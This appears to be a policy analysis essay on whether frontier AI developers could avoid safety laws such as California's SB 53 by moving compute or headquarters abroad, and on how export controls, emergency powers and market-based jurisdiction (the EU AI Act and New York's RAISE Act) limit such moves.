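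The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside it that supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of this memory. Advanced packaging, another factory step, joins the processor and memory into a single unit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a supply chain under increasing strain as spending on AI chips rises into the hundreds of billions of dollars. A developer that already has money and a powered building may therefore still have to wait for chips.

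Huawei is the main alternative for a developer that cannot buy chips from American designers, but its output is small. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that this concentration makes hardware much easier for governments to control than data, algorithms or trained models, which people can copy. However, an airliner can carry thousands of chips, so although the supply chain ties a developer to certain suppliers, and to the governments with power over them, it doesn't tie the developer to any one site.

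### Compute by country

Most AI chips end up in the United States. Using customs records and production data, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72 percent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 had gone there, about 10 percent to China, including chips made in China, and roughly 18 percent to all other countries combined. An older Epoch AI count of large chip clusters found a similar distribution. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects little change by 2031.

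| Measure | United States | China | Everywhere else |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute delivered, 2022 to October 2026 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| Performance of large chip clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% |
| Forecast share of compute, 2031 | about 69% | about 15% | about 16% |

The rows measure slightly different things, so small differences between them mean little. China's share is the least certain. By Epoch AI's middle estimate, smugglers had brought in chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the compute in the country.

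A chip's location doesn't determine who uses it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that many large systems are available remotely through cloud services, as they were to the Chinese companies that rented data centers in Malaysia.

### Would leaving pay?

With Anthropic's 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, we can repeat the refinery calculation for a frontier developer. In the second quarter of 2026, compute cost Anthropic $5.6 billion, against revenue of $11.6 billion (Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Revenue rose to $17.0 billion in the third quarter (Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

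The cost of complying with safety rules is harder to estimate. An assumed cost of $100 million a year would cover 200 specialists at $500,000 each, which is probably more than a law as mild as SB 53 would require. That is about 0.15 percent of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Its present value is $1.25 billion at the 8 percent discount rate used in the refinery example.

We also assume that the rule covers only training inside the United States, that the destination has no safety rule, and that Anthropic does all its training at one site. Each assumption makes leaving look more attractive. SB 53 itself would still apply after such a move.

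One example of a fixed site is the data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Anthropic uses chips that Amazon owns. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* puts its capital cost at $39.3 billion. To earn that back evenly over five years, the site would have to bring in at least $655 million a month.

**Moving existing compute.** Trucks and planes could take the chips abroad, but the buildings, cooling and power equipment would stay in Indiana. If these make up a quarter of the cost, replacing them would take about $9.8 billion. Leaving the chips idle for three months would add $2.0 billion. The move would therefore cost $11.8 billion to save $1.25 billion.

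Anthropic could instead leave its chips where they are and rent others abroad. In May 2026 it agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, for access to the two Colossus data centers, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). If equivalent chips abroad cost 10 percent more, Anthropic would pay an extra $1.5 billion a year to avoid $100 million in compliance costs. Renting abroad would save money only if the price difference were less than about 0.7 percent.

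A developer in a hurry would struggle to get such a price. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss primarily on a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations and $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts.

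There may also be too few chips to rent. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). All the countries outside the United States and China together have about that much compute, and other customers are already using much of it.

If a new data center like New Carlisle cost 5 percent more abroad, the extra $2.0 billion would exceed the $1.25 billion saved, and Anthropic would build at home. But if the foreign site could also open two months sooner, the extra time would be worth another $1.3 billion, and Anthropic would build there.

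| Illustrative choice | Extra cost of going abroad | Yearly compliance cost that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Move the existing site | $11.8 billion, once | $943 million |
| Rent abroad at 10% more | $1.5 billion a year | $1.5 billion |
| Build the next site abroad, 5% dearer | $2.0 billion, once | $157 million |
| Build it abroad, 5% dearer but two months sooner | $0.7 billion, once | $52 million |

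The results depend heavily on the assumptions, but a safety plan costs little compared with compute. Access to power could easily matter more. With these figures, a foreign site that opened more than three months sooner would be the better choice even if the United States had no safety rule. An official who later saw the data center built abroad might wrongly blame the rule.

The results would be quite different if a rule delayed the developer as well as costing it money. Suppose a regulator could halt training until it was satisfied with the safety plan, and this left the site idle for one month each year. This would cost the developer $655 million a year, easily enough to justify building the next data center abroad but not enough to justify moving the existing one. Hold points like those in a British nuclear licence would therefore give developers a much stronger reason to build elsewhere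 than SB 53 does.

### Who has sunk the money

Frontier developers mostly rent their computing power, whereas an oil company usually owns its refinery. The company with billions of dollars invested in a fixed site is therefore often not the one that writes the AI safety framework. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The refinery comparison fits Google and Meta better because they also develop frontier models and own most of the chips they use.

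Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). If Anthropic left New Carlisle, Amazon would own the empty buildings.

Long contracts can tie a tenant to a site almost as firmly as ownership. By early November 2026, Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. A developer that abandoned a leased data center would normally have to keep paying for it or find someone to take it over. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers have no such ties.

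How strongly a data center ties a developer to a location depends on the contract. Either side can end the May 2026 agreement between SpaceX and Anthropic on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could leave after paying about three months' rent, or $3.75 billion. A general commitment to buy cloud services might let a developer choose which country's data centers to use, but a lease on a particular building would not.

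Renting can also reduce what a government loses when an AI developer leaves, because the data center's owner can look for another tenant. A refinery, by contrast, usually closes when its owner leaves. OpenAI had planned to expand at Abilene, Texas, but decided to put the capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900-megawatt site, so Texas still got a data center (Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*). When another tenant is likely, a government has less reason to give in to a developer's threat to leave, at least while demand for compute remains strong.

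### Chips that age faster than refineries

An AI chip loses much of its value within a few years, whereas a refinery can run for fifty. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projects that OpenAI's next Texas site, about 20 kilometres from Abilene, will cost $53.0 billion and provide as much compute as 3.6 million H100s. That is about $14,600 per H100-equivalent, compared with $30,600 at Abilene. Once the new site opens, a developer leaving Abilene would give up equipment it could replace for about half the original price.

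According to Stanford HAI, the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold each year since 2022. If that continues, about 70 percent of the compute in use a year from now is not running yet. A frontier developer therefore nearly always has to decide where to make its next large investment in chips, unlike an oil company that has just built a refinery.

Contracts and power connections slow this cycle down. Developers and cloud companies choose sites a year or more before the chips arrive, so they have already settled where much of next year's compute will go. The buildings and substations also outlast the chips, and the electricity supply is probably a data center's longest-lasting anchor. Anthropic's new chip leases run for five years, but some of its power agreements run for twenty. When the first chips at such a site become obsolete, the cheapest place for their replacements will often be the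 same building.

### Tied to the United States, not to California

Unlike refineries, AI data centers are often outside the territory of the government that writes the safety rules. California passed the safety law SB 53, and OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, but Epoch AI finds the most large AI data centers in Texas, Ohio, Virginia, Nebraska and Iowa.

| Developer | Headquarters | Where some of its largest sites are |
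|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | San Francisco, California | Texas |
| Anthropic | San Francisco, California | Indiana, Tennessee |

If Anthropic moved its headquarters from San Francisco to Austin, it would not have to move any chips. Its data centers in Indiana and Tennessee would make leaving the United States expensive, but they give California no extra leverage over the company. California has to rely on its other attractions, chiefly the researchers who want to live there. If the company left, California would also lose less than a state losing a refinery, since the company's operations there are offices and well-paid staff.

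Texas and Indiana have data centers, but a developer could fairly easily avoid a state safety rule that applied only to training within the state. It could move its next training run to a site in another state, much as American manufacturers shifted production out of counties with strict air pollution rules. Moving to another state would not avoid a national rule.

Colossus 2 is a small example of a project split across state lines. The data center is in Memphis, on Tennessee's southern border, but SpaceXAI installed gas turbines to power it just across the border in Mississippi. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* suggests that the company may have done this to get the turbines approved faster. Electricity is easy to send across a state border, so even the power supply did not tie the whole project to one regulator.

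### New capacity abroad

The tie to the United States could weaken as other countries build large sites. In 2025 OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 announced a 1-gigawatt data center in Abu Dhabi, part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus. Gulf governments can offer cheap energy, land and quick decisions. Europe 2031 counts almost 24 gigawatts in a group of planned projects outside the United States and Europe, more than the 21 gigawatts it expects all of Europe to have by 2031.

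Some of these projects will be finished late or not at all. Europe 2031 notes that they may face a higher risk of failure than American or European projects. Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that the war in Iran could disrupt Gulf investment in AI if a crisis in the Strait of Hormuz dragged on. The data centers would also need chips from the same suppliers as everyone else.

More foreign capacity may not make it easier for a frontier developer to leave, because the developer's own needs are growing too. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year up to 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. If the leading developers keep growing faster than everyone else, they will need a larger share of the world's chips each year, and foreign data centers could expand quickly and still never have room for them.

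A developer that didn't need to match its biggest rivals could train a model covered by SB 53 almost anywhere. Ten thousand H100s could reach the law's threshold in about four months, and many countries have room for that many. New Carlisle, by contrast, has the computing power of 818,000 H100s. Fixed sites therefore constrain the leading developers most.

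## Whether a government can stop an AI developer from leaving

Leaving the United States would be expensive for a leading AI developer, and the government might forbid it. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that the president already has the legal power to block a departure and would probably use it. If so, a developer could not credibly resist federal rules by threatening to relocate.

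The essay concerns a complete break with the United States. A developer that moved its headquarters to London but kept renting Amazon's computers in Indiana would not have broken away completely, because the US government could still put pressure on Amazon.

1. To become independent, the company must take its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, including its model weights.
2. Moving chips abroad counts as an export, and the president controls exports of advanced chips.
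3. The president can also block the company's foreign transactions under emergency economic powers.
4. The company could not move in secret.
5. If it left its American assets behind, it would lose its competitive position.
6. Officials, Congress and the public would support stopping it.

### Export controls on chips

The Export Administration Regulations cover American goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. Redwood Research is right that taking an item out of the country counts as an export even if nobody buys it, so a developer that flew its own chips to its own building in Toronto would be exporting them.

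But many exports need no licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the destinations that require one for advanced chips under the rule that took effect on 19 November: three groups of countries, which include China, Russia and much of the Middle East, plus Singapore and four other countries named individually. Britain, Canada and Japan are not among them, so an American developer could generally ship its chips to Toronto without asking BIS. It could also ship them to its own data center in Singapore, under the exemption for companies with American headquarters. It would lose that exemption if it moved its headquarters to Singapore.

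The president would therefore have to change the rules to stop a move to a close ally, but could do so quickly. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 largely exempts BIS from the usual duty to consult the public before issuing a rule, and from the usual route for challenging a rule in court. BIS released the November rule on a Sunday and it took effect that Thursday. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which supports Redwood Research's view that the White House can control export policy directly. BIS had acted just as abruptly in January 2020, when it began requiring a licence to send certain AI software for analysing satellite images to any country except Canada.

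A developer that left its chips behind would have trouble replacing them, because American export controls also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, including those TSMC makes in Taiwan. In 2020 the United States used such a rule against the Chinese company Huawei, and TSMC stopped supplying it. Redwood Research cites Huawei as a precedent for blocking a departing developer's exports. The case is a better precedent for cutting off a company already abroad, since Huawei was a foreign customer, not an American company moving its own property.

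### Emergency powers over money and weights

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the president block dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. A relocating developer would almost certainly deal with a foreign bank, landlord or subsidiary, so these powers could reach it even if it took no chips with it. In 2023 President Biden used the act to restrict American investment in Chinese chips and AI.

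Since the departing company would be American, government lawyers would have to explain why the threat came from abroad. They might say that a foreign government could gain control of the company's models. Courts would probably accept this argument, since they have rarely questioned a president's declaration of an emergency.

Courts limit what the president can then do. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. Redwood Research distinguishes tariffs, which are taxes, from an order to stop a company leaving, which would be an outright restriction. The distinction is persuasive, because the act expressly lets the president prohibit exports of property in which there is a foreign interest and never mentions tariffs. However, three of the six justices in the majority also reasoned that a president needs clear permission from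 Congress to use a power of such economic importance. A developer could make the same argument against an order that kept one of the country's most valuable companies from leaving.

Model weights are a harder case for the government. IEEPA does not let the president restrict exports of "information or informational materials", and in 2020 two federal judges relied partly on this exception when they blocked an attempt to ban the Chinese-owned app TikTok. A developer could argue that a file of weights is information. The exception does not cover some information already under export control, so the government would probably have a stronger case if weights were on the control list.

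Model weights were briefly subject to US export controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* describes as the first export control on model weights. It covered unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, about the same threshold as SB 53. It also required licences to export advanced chips worldwide, although it exempted 18 close allies from most of the burden. American cloud companies that wanted a general permission to build abroad had to keep at least half their AI compute in the United States.

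The rule never took full effect. Two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it (BIS, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The Commerce Department circulated a replacement in February 2026 and withdrew it two weeks later without giving a reason (Freifeld, *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*, 2026). The November 2026 rule formally removed most of the original rule, including the entry for model weights.

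Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* states that moving a company's intellectual property abroad would be illegal. A commenter on LessWrong objects that no export restriction covers AI weights, and the November rule supports the objection. Unless the president acts first, a developer can generally send its weights to Britain or Canada without a licence.

The government also has much less power over staff. IEEPA exempts ordinary travel, and the United States does not normally stop citizens from moving abroad, whereas China barred two of Manus's founders from leaving. Former employees of Meta and Google DeepMind founded the French developer Mistral without much objection from the US government. Redwood Research accepts that individuals could leave with their private money, but expects them to fall behind without the company's chips, funds and intellectual property.

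### Secrecy and location verification

A frontier developer could hardly leave in secret. It would have to coordinate hundreds or thousands of employees, and most of its chips sit in a few enormous buildings. Redwood Research notes that smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, while a frontier developer would need to move millions.

Even large-scale smuggling would be too slow. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports tighter controls, cites a *Financial Times* report that smugglers took more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China in three months. If three-quarters of New Carlisle's $39.3 billion cost is movable equipment, as the earlier example assumed, smuggling it out at $1 billion every three months would take about seven years, and most of the chips would be obsolete by then.

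Location verification could make chip smuggling harder. In one method, a server at a known location sends a signal to a chip and times the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre. If the round trip from a server in Singapore takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server, so it cannot be in Beijing, which is more than 4,000 kilometres away.

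The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require checks of this sort, but it would do little to keep an American developer from leaving. The June 2026 text from the House Rules Committee (2026) applies to chips that companies export or move within a foreign country, so it would not cover the chips in Indiana. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an earlier version let periodic on-site audits replace electronic tracking. Officials could learn that a chip had gone missing but could not turn it off, because the bill does not require a kill switch, as CAIS Action Fund stresses in its defense of the bill, *The Chip Security Act*.

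Nvidia already has its own tracking tool. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December 2026 that no company could stop smuggling on its own (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

### Would the president want to stop it?

Recent chip policy gives mixed evidence about the president's willingness to act. In January 2026 BIS began considering licences for some advanced chips for China case by case, after years of refusing them by default (Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026)). In 2025 Nvidia lobbied, with White House backing, to remove a chip-export measure from the annual defence bill.

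Congress is now pushing for tighter controls. Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in July that the Senate's defence bill would include three chip measures. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed them on 3 December, and Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that this was the last approval they needed to join the final package. Besides the Chip Security Act, they are:

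- the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips
- the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment and give partner countries 150 days to align their own controls.

Congress had not passed the package by 5 December. The measures show strong support for keeping chips from China, but they would not stop a developer from moving to Britain.

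One LessWrong commenter asked how Redwood Research's argument fits with a president who goes out of his way to let Nvidia sell to China. The essay's author agreed that this was weak evidence of a more permissive administration, but replied that Nvidia's profits and jobs stay in the United States when it sells chips abroad. A departing developer would take profits with it, and the government would struggle to bring it back.

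That seems right for a sudden departure, especially to a rival country. It is less clear for a company that is on good terms with the president and wants to move to an ally. Redwood Research itself mentions Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War over military use of its models, during which Anthropic faced threats of losing all its defence contracts. By contrast, *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang told senators President Trump had called twice during Huang's brief absence as Nvidia's chief executive. A president with discretion over a power may use it against one company but not another.

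American companies that moved their legal homes abroad to save tax are a partial precedent. In 2015 the government let the medical device maker Medtronic become Irish while it kept its main offices in Minnesota. The next year the Treasury tightened its tax rules, and two days later Pfizer abandoned a $160 billion merger that would have made it Irish too. The government had tolerated many such moves before it stopped the largest one. It would probably react faster to an AI developer because AI is militarily important.

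### Leaving a little at a time

A developer could leave gradually by putting more of its new computers abroad. Suppose it starts with all its compute in the United States, triples the total each year and builds half of the new capacity in other countries. A third of its compute would be abroad after one year and 44 percent after two, without the developer moving any chips out of American data centers.

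Using foreign subsidiaries would make a gradual departure look even more like normal business. Google DeepMind, a leading developer, already has its headquarters in London and an American parent company. Redwood Research expects a gradual departure to provoke a substantial backlash too, but officials would have to decide when ordinary expansion had become an attempt to leave, and much of the compute might already be abroad by then.

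The government would still have some control over a developer that left. The November rule applies to advanced chips even after they leave the United States, including when a data center abroad starts using them to serve Chinese companies. BIS could write a similar rule for a developer that cut its American ties, and could stop it from buying the next generation of chips.

The developer would also need money. One LessWrong commenter, citing the data company Crunchbase, says venture capital investment in 2025 was $340 billion in the United States, about 60 percent of the world total, and $58 billion in Europe. Another commenter doubts that any country is both rich enough to host a frontier developer and independent enough to resist American pressure. Gradual diversion is therefore much easier than a complete break, but it may leave the developer dependent on American investors and suppliers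 for years.

### The government that wants the rule may not have the power

Redwood Research's argument relies on powers that belong to the federal executive. California, which enacted SB 53, has no comparable power to keep a developer in the state or the country.

The Constitution limits a state's power to keep business within its borders. In 1923 the Supreme Court struck down a West Virginia law that made pipeline companies supply in-state customers before sending gas elsewhere. California can require large employers to give 60 days' notice before moving most of an establishment's operations more than 100 miles away. OpenAI has also promised the state's attorney general 21 days' notice before moving its headquarters, but neither notice requirement gives the state power to block a move.

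A president who opposed California's safety rule would have little reason to help the state keep a company, and the Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws. The president might still cite national security to stop the company from leaving the country. But neither export controls nor an emergency order against foreign transactions would prevent a move from San Francisco to Austin.

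The difference affects how seriously California's legislators should take a threat to leave. In the earlier bargaining example, a government valued a company's presence ten times as much as a rule, so it would give up the rule if it thought the chance of departure was above 10 percent. Suppose legislators see a 30 percent chance that a developer will try to leave the United States over the rule, and an 80 percent chance that the president would stop it. The chance of losing the developer is then 6 percent, so they should keep the rule. If the developer threatens to move to Texas instead, nobody will stop it, so the chance of losing it stays at 30 percent and they should give in.

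If the president supported a federal safety rule, the same administration could enforce it and block an abrupt move abroad, so a developer's threat to leave would carry much less weight. But blocking even one move might give founders a reason to start their companies in other countries, as Gordon expects some Chinese founders to do after the Manus case.

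## Rules attached to the market instead of the site

California could not stop an AI developer from moving to Texas, but SB 53 would still apply to the developer. When a law applies to a company because of something the company wants to keep, such as its customers, the location of its offices or computers makes little difference.

### Four jurisdictional hooks

A government can base its jurisdiction over a developer on the developer's site, its sales, where it is based or an input it needs. The developer has to give up something different to escape each kind of jurisdiction.

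| Hook | Example | What a developer gives up to escape |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Seveso III, for chemical plants | Work at that location |
| Sale or use | The European Union's AI Act | Customers in that market |
| Company home | The American chip rule's exemption for firms with American headquarters | Its head office, and any staff who refuse to move |
| Input | American controls on chips made abroad with American technology | The leading AI chips |

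A developer can most easily avoid rules that apply where a model is trained, because it can choose another place for its next training run. Rules that apply wherever the model is sold are much harder to avoid, just as port inspections are for foreign shipowners.

### What the three laws cover

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, which are finished products such as recruitment tools, and for the general-purpose models inside them. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53, poses "systemic risk". A company that provides such a model must assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

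Article 2 of the EU AI Act applies these duties to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is located. Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time. Access over a network counts as making it available, so the duties apply even if the weights stay on a server in Ohio.

Article 2 also applies the Act to AI systems whose output is used in the EU. In an example on the European Commission's *Recital 22* page, a European company sends data to a contractor abroad, who runs it through an AI system and sends back only the results. The system never enters the European market, but the Act still applies, to prevent companies from getting around it. This provision doesn't cover general-purpose models.

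SB 53 has no clause about territory. In the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), whether a company is a frontier developer depends only on its training compute, and the main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Read literally, these duties cover a company in Oslo that has never dealt with California. In practice, a California court can hear a case only if the company has some connection with the state, and courts there presume that state laws do not cover conduct entirely outside California unless the legislature clearly intended them to.

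New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), amendments signed in March 2026 aligned it with California's law. But New York added a clause that limits the act to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state (New York State Senate, 2026). Either building a model in New York or selling it there can bring it under the act, so a model that engineers in Manhattan helped to build is covered even if nobody in New York can buy it.

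Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus the unpaid share.

### Moving the headquarters but keeping the customers

If a San Francisco developer moved its headquarters to London and its training to Canada but kept selling to the same customers, the EU, California and New York laws would all still apply. The developer would still place its model on the EU market and deploy it in New York. For California, it would still have trained a frontier model, and its customers there would give the state's courts a reason to hear a case.

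The move might make enforcement harder, because the staff and records would be abroad. The EU deals with this partly by requiring foreign providers to appoint a representative in the Union. Mondaq's *A Practical Guide to the Extraterritorial Reach of the AI Act* calls this representative's role crucial. Fines also matter more when inspectors are far away. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which a developer with revenue of $68 billion a year, Anthropic's third-quarter rate, earns in about eight minutes. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly revenue, which would be about $2 billion for the same developer.

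### How far a US state can reach

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between the states. Courts have inferred that states may not unduly restrict that trade even when Congress has passed no law, a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. The most important recent case on the doctrine, National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023), concerned a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in tight confinement.

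In 2018 California voters approved Proposition 12, which banned the sale in the state of pork from pigs kept in very small enclosures, wherever the pigs were raised. California imports most of its pork, so farmers elsewhere would bear most of the cost. They argued that a state law is almost always invalid if in practice it controls business outside the state. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that rule, and it upheld Proposition 12.

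The justices disagreed about almost everything else. Under an older test, from *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a law that treats local and outside firms alike is invalid if its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" relative to its local benefits. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) counts six justices who thought courts could still use this test and five who thought the farmers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. The farmers lost because only four justices held both views. Of the five who voted to uphold the law, three thought judges could not weigh money against a moral benefit, and the other two saw no substantial burden.

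*Ross* helps states that want to regulate AI, but Proposition 12 applied to a sale in California. SB 53's central duty instead applies to anyone who has trained a large enough model. California would have a fairly strong case against a developer based in San Francisco or selling to Californians, but a weak one against the company in Oslo. American Innovators Network (2025), an advocacy group, points to a footnote in *Ross* suggesting that other parts of the Constitution may limit a state's territorial reach. New York's scope clause should make its law easier to defend.

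Lawyers also disagree about how much a developer can adapt its product to each state. *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, argues that the validity of state internet laws should depend partly on whether a service can locate its users. *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that modern services can do this, so differing state rules do not in themselves create an unconstitutional burden. By contrast, *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, published by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, argues that recent state proposals impose costs on interstate commerce that substantially outweigh their local benefits.

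The Harvard argument is convincing for features such as age checks, which a company can switch on in one state, but less so for a safety framework. A developer can block users in California, but it can't protect its model weights from theft for Californians alone. In *Ross*, four justices noted that farmers could raise separate pigs for California. A developer has no cheap equivalent, although it can comply everywhere or leave the market.

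The Supreme Court has not settled what happens when state laws conflict. So far, California and New York mostly differ in ways a developer can handle. California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident and New York allows 72 hours, so a developer that meets New York's deadline normally meets California's too.

### The Brussels effect

When a company follows one market's strict rule everywhere because that is cheaper than making two versions of its product, the rule also protects people outside that market. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, called the European version the Brussels effect in her 2020 book *The Brussels Effect*. Josephson's *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence* sets out Bradford's five conditions for the effect and applies them to possible Californian rules.

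**Market size.** A company will comply only if the market is worth more to it than the cost of compliance. If Europe supplied 15 percent of that $68 billion in revenue, leaving would risk $10.2 billion a year to save perhaps $100 million. A country that supplied 0.1 percent, or $68 million, would lose the developer if it imposed the same rule.

The government needs regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise to find violations and the power to punish them. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* describes 2026 amendments that gave the EU's AI Office new enforcement powers.

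The government must want **stringent standards**. The EU became less demanding when the same amendments postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), but they did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

The law must regulate **inelastic targets**, meaning things the company cannot move to escape it. Ships and hazardous waste do not meet this condition, and a training run may not either, but a sale to a customer in Berlin does.

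**Non-divisibility** requires that following one standard everywhere be cheaper than splitting the product. Training costs so much that developers would rather not train a separate model for Europe. But they can easily change the service around the model by turning off a feature or adding a warning in one country.

Josephson thought a California effect about 80 percent likely for rules on training data and for risk-based rules like the EU's, but only 20 percent likely for rules triggered by training compute. One reason for the low figure was a lack of public will to regulate large models, though the passage of SB 53 has since weakened that reason. The other was that a developer could save a copy of a model partway through training and sell that less capable version in the strict market.

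This second problem is smaller under SB 53 than Josephson expected. The law regulates the developer, so a company that sells Californians an early copy is still a frontier developer if it finishes training the larger model. Selling an early copy could work under the EU's rules, which apply to each model the company sells, but the copy would have to stay below 10^25 operations. That is about 3 percent of the training compute for a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, and European customers would probably notice the difference.

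It is also hard to tell whether the effect has already happened. The leading developers each publish one safety framework for the whole world, but according to SB 53's findings, they did so voluntarily before the law required it.

Governments can also copy each other's rules. Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* reports that European policymakers intended the AI Act as a model for other countries, but argues that the Act's influence will depend on the quality of the regulation. New York, for example, adopted California's language, but this isn't a clear case of a strict rule spreading, because New York replaced much of its own bill to match California's law.

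### Withholding products from Europe

A company can respond to a sale rule by not selling. AI companies have done this several times in Europe.

| Product | What happened | Law at issue | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI blocked users in Italy from 31 March 2023, after an order from the privacy regulator | Privacy | Returned on 28 April with an age check and clearer privacy notices |
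| Google Bard | Google launched in 180 countries in May 2023, but not in the EU | Privacy | Launched in the EU on 13 July 2023 |
| Apple Intelligence | Apple said in June 2024 that it would hold the features back | Competition | Reached European iPhones on 31 March 2025, five months after American ones |
| Meta's Llama models that process images | Meta said in July 2024 that it would not release them in the EU | Mainly privacy | The September 2024 licence excluded EU companies and residents, as did the April 2025 licence for Llama 4 |

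Three of the four products arrived within a year. Meta's exclusion lasted longer, but its licence still let Europeans use products that other companies built with the models. Regulators won some changes in return for entry, most clearly in Italy.

None of these cases involved a safety-plan rule, so they are only indirect evidence about one. The companies' explanations may also be incomplete. The update that brought Apple's features to European iPhones also added French, German, Italian and Spanish, so Apple may have had other reasons to wait. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) lists legal concerns as one of six kinds of reason why organisations abandon AI systems or never build them, along with limited resources and technical difficulties. On the other hand, a list of public announcements leaves out products that companies kept out of Europe without saying so.

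A chip shortage makes withholding cheaper, because a developer that stops serving Europe can use the freed computers for customers elsewhere. But in the example with $10.2 billion of European revenue, leaving would save money only if the developer replaced at least 99 percent of those sales. Delay costs far less, which may be why companies choose it more often.

Withholding a model from the European market protects Europeans from some harms, such as bad advice from a chatbot, but not from someone in another country using the model to help make a biological weapon.

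### Restructuring to fall outside the definitions

A developer may also be able to change its legal category while keeping its customers. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, call this "avoision", conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion that follows a law's wording but defeats its purpose. They describe three ways a company might do this under the AI Act.

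One way to avoid these rules is to get outside the law's scope. A company could run its AI system abroad and have a person there read the output and make the decision that affects a European customer. The company would then argue that Europe had received a human decision, not the output of an AI system. It could also argue that its servers are outside Europe. Google made a similar argument when users sued it under an Illinois law on biometric data, saying that the relevant conduct had taken place on remote servers. The court let the case continue because Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from Illinois.

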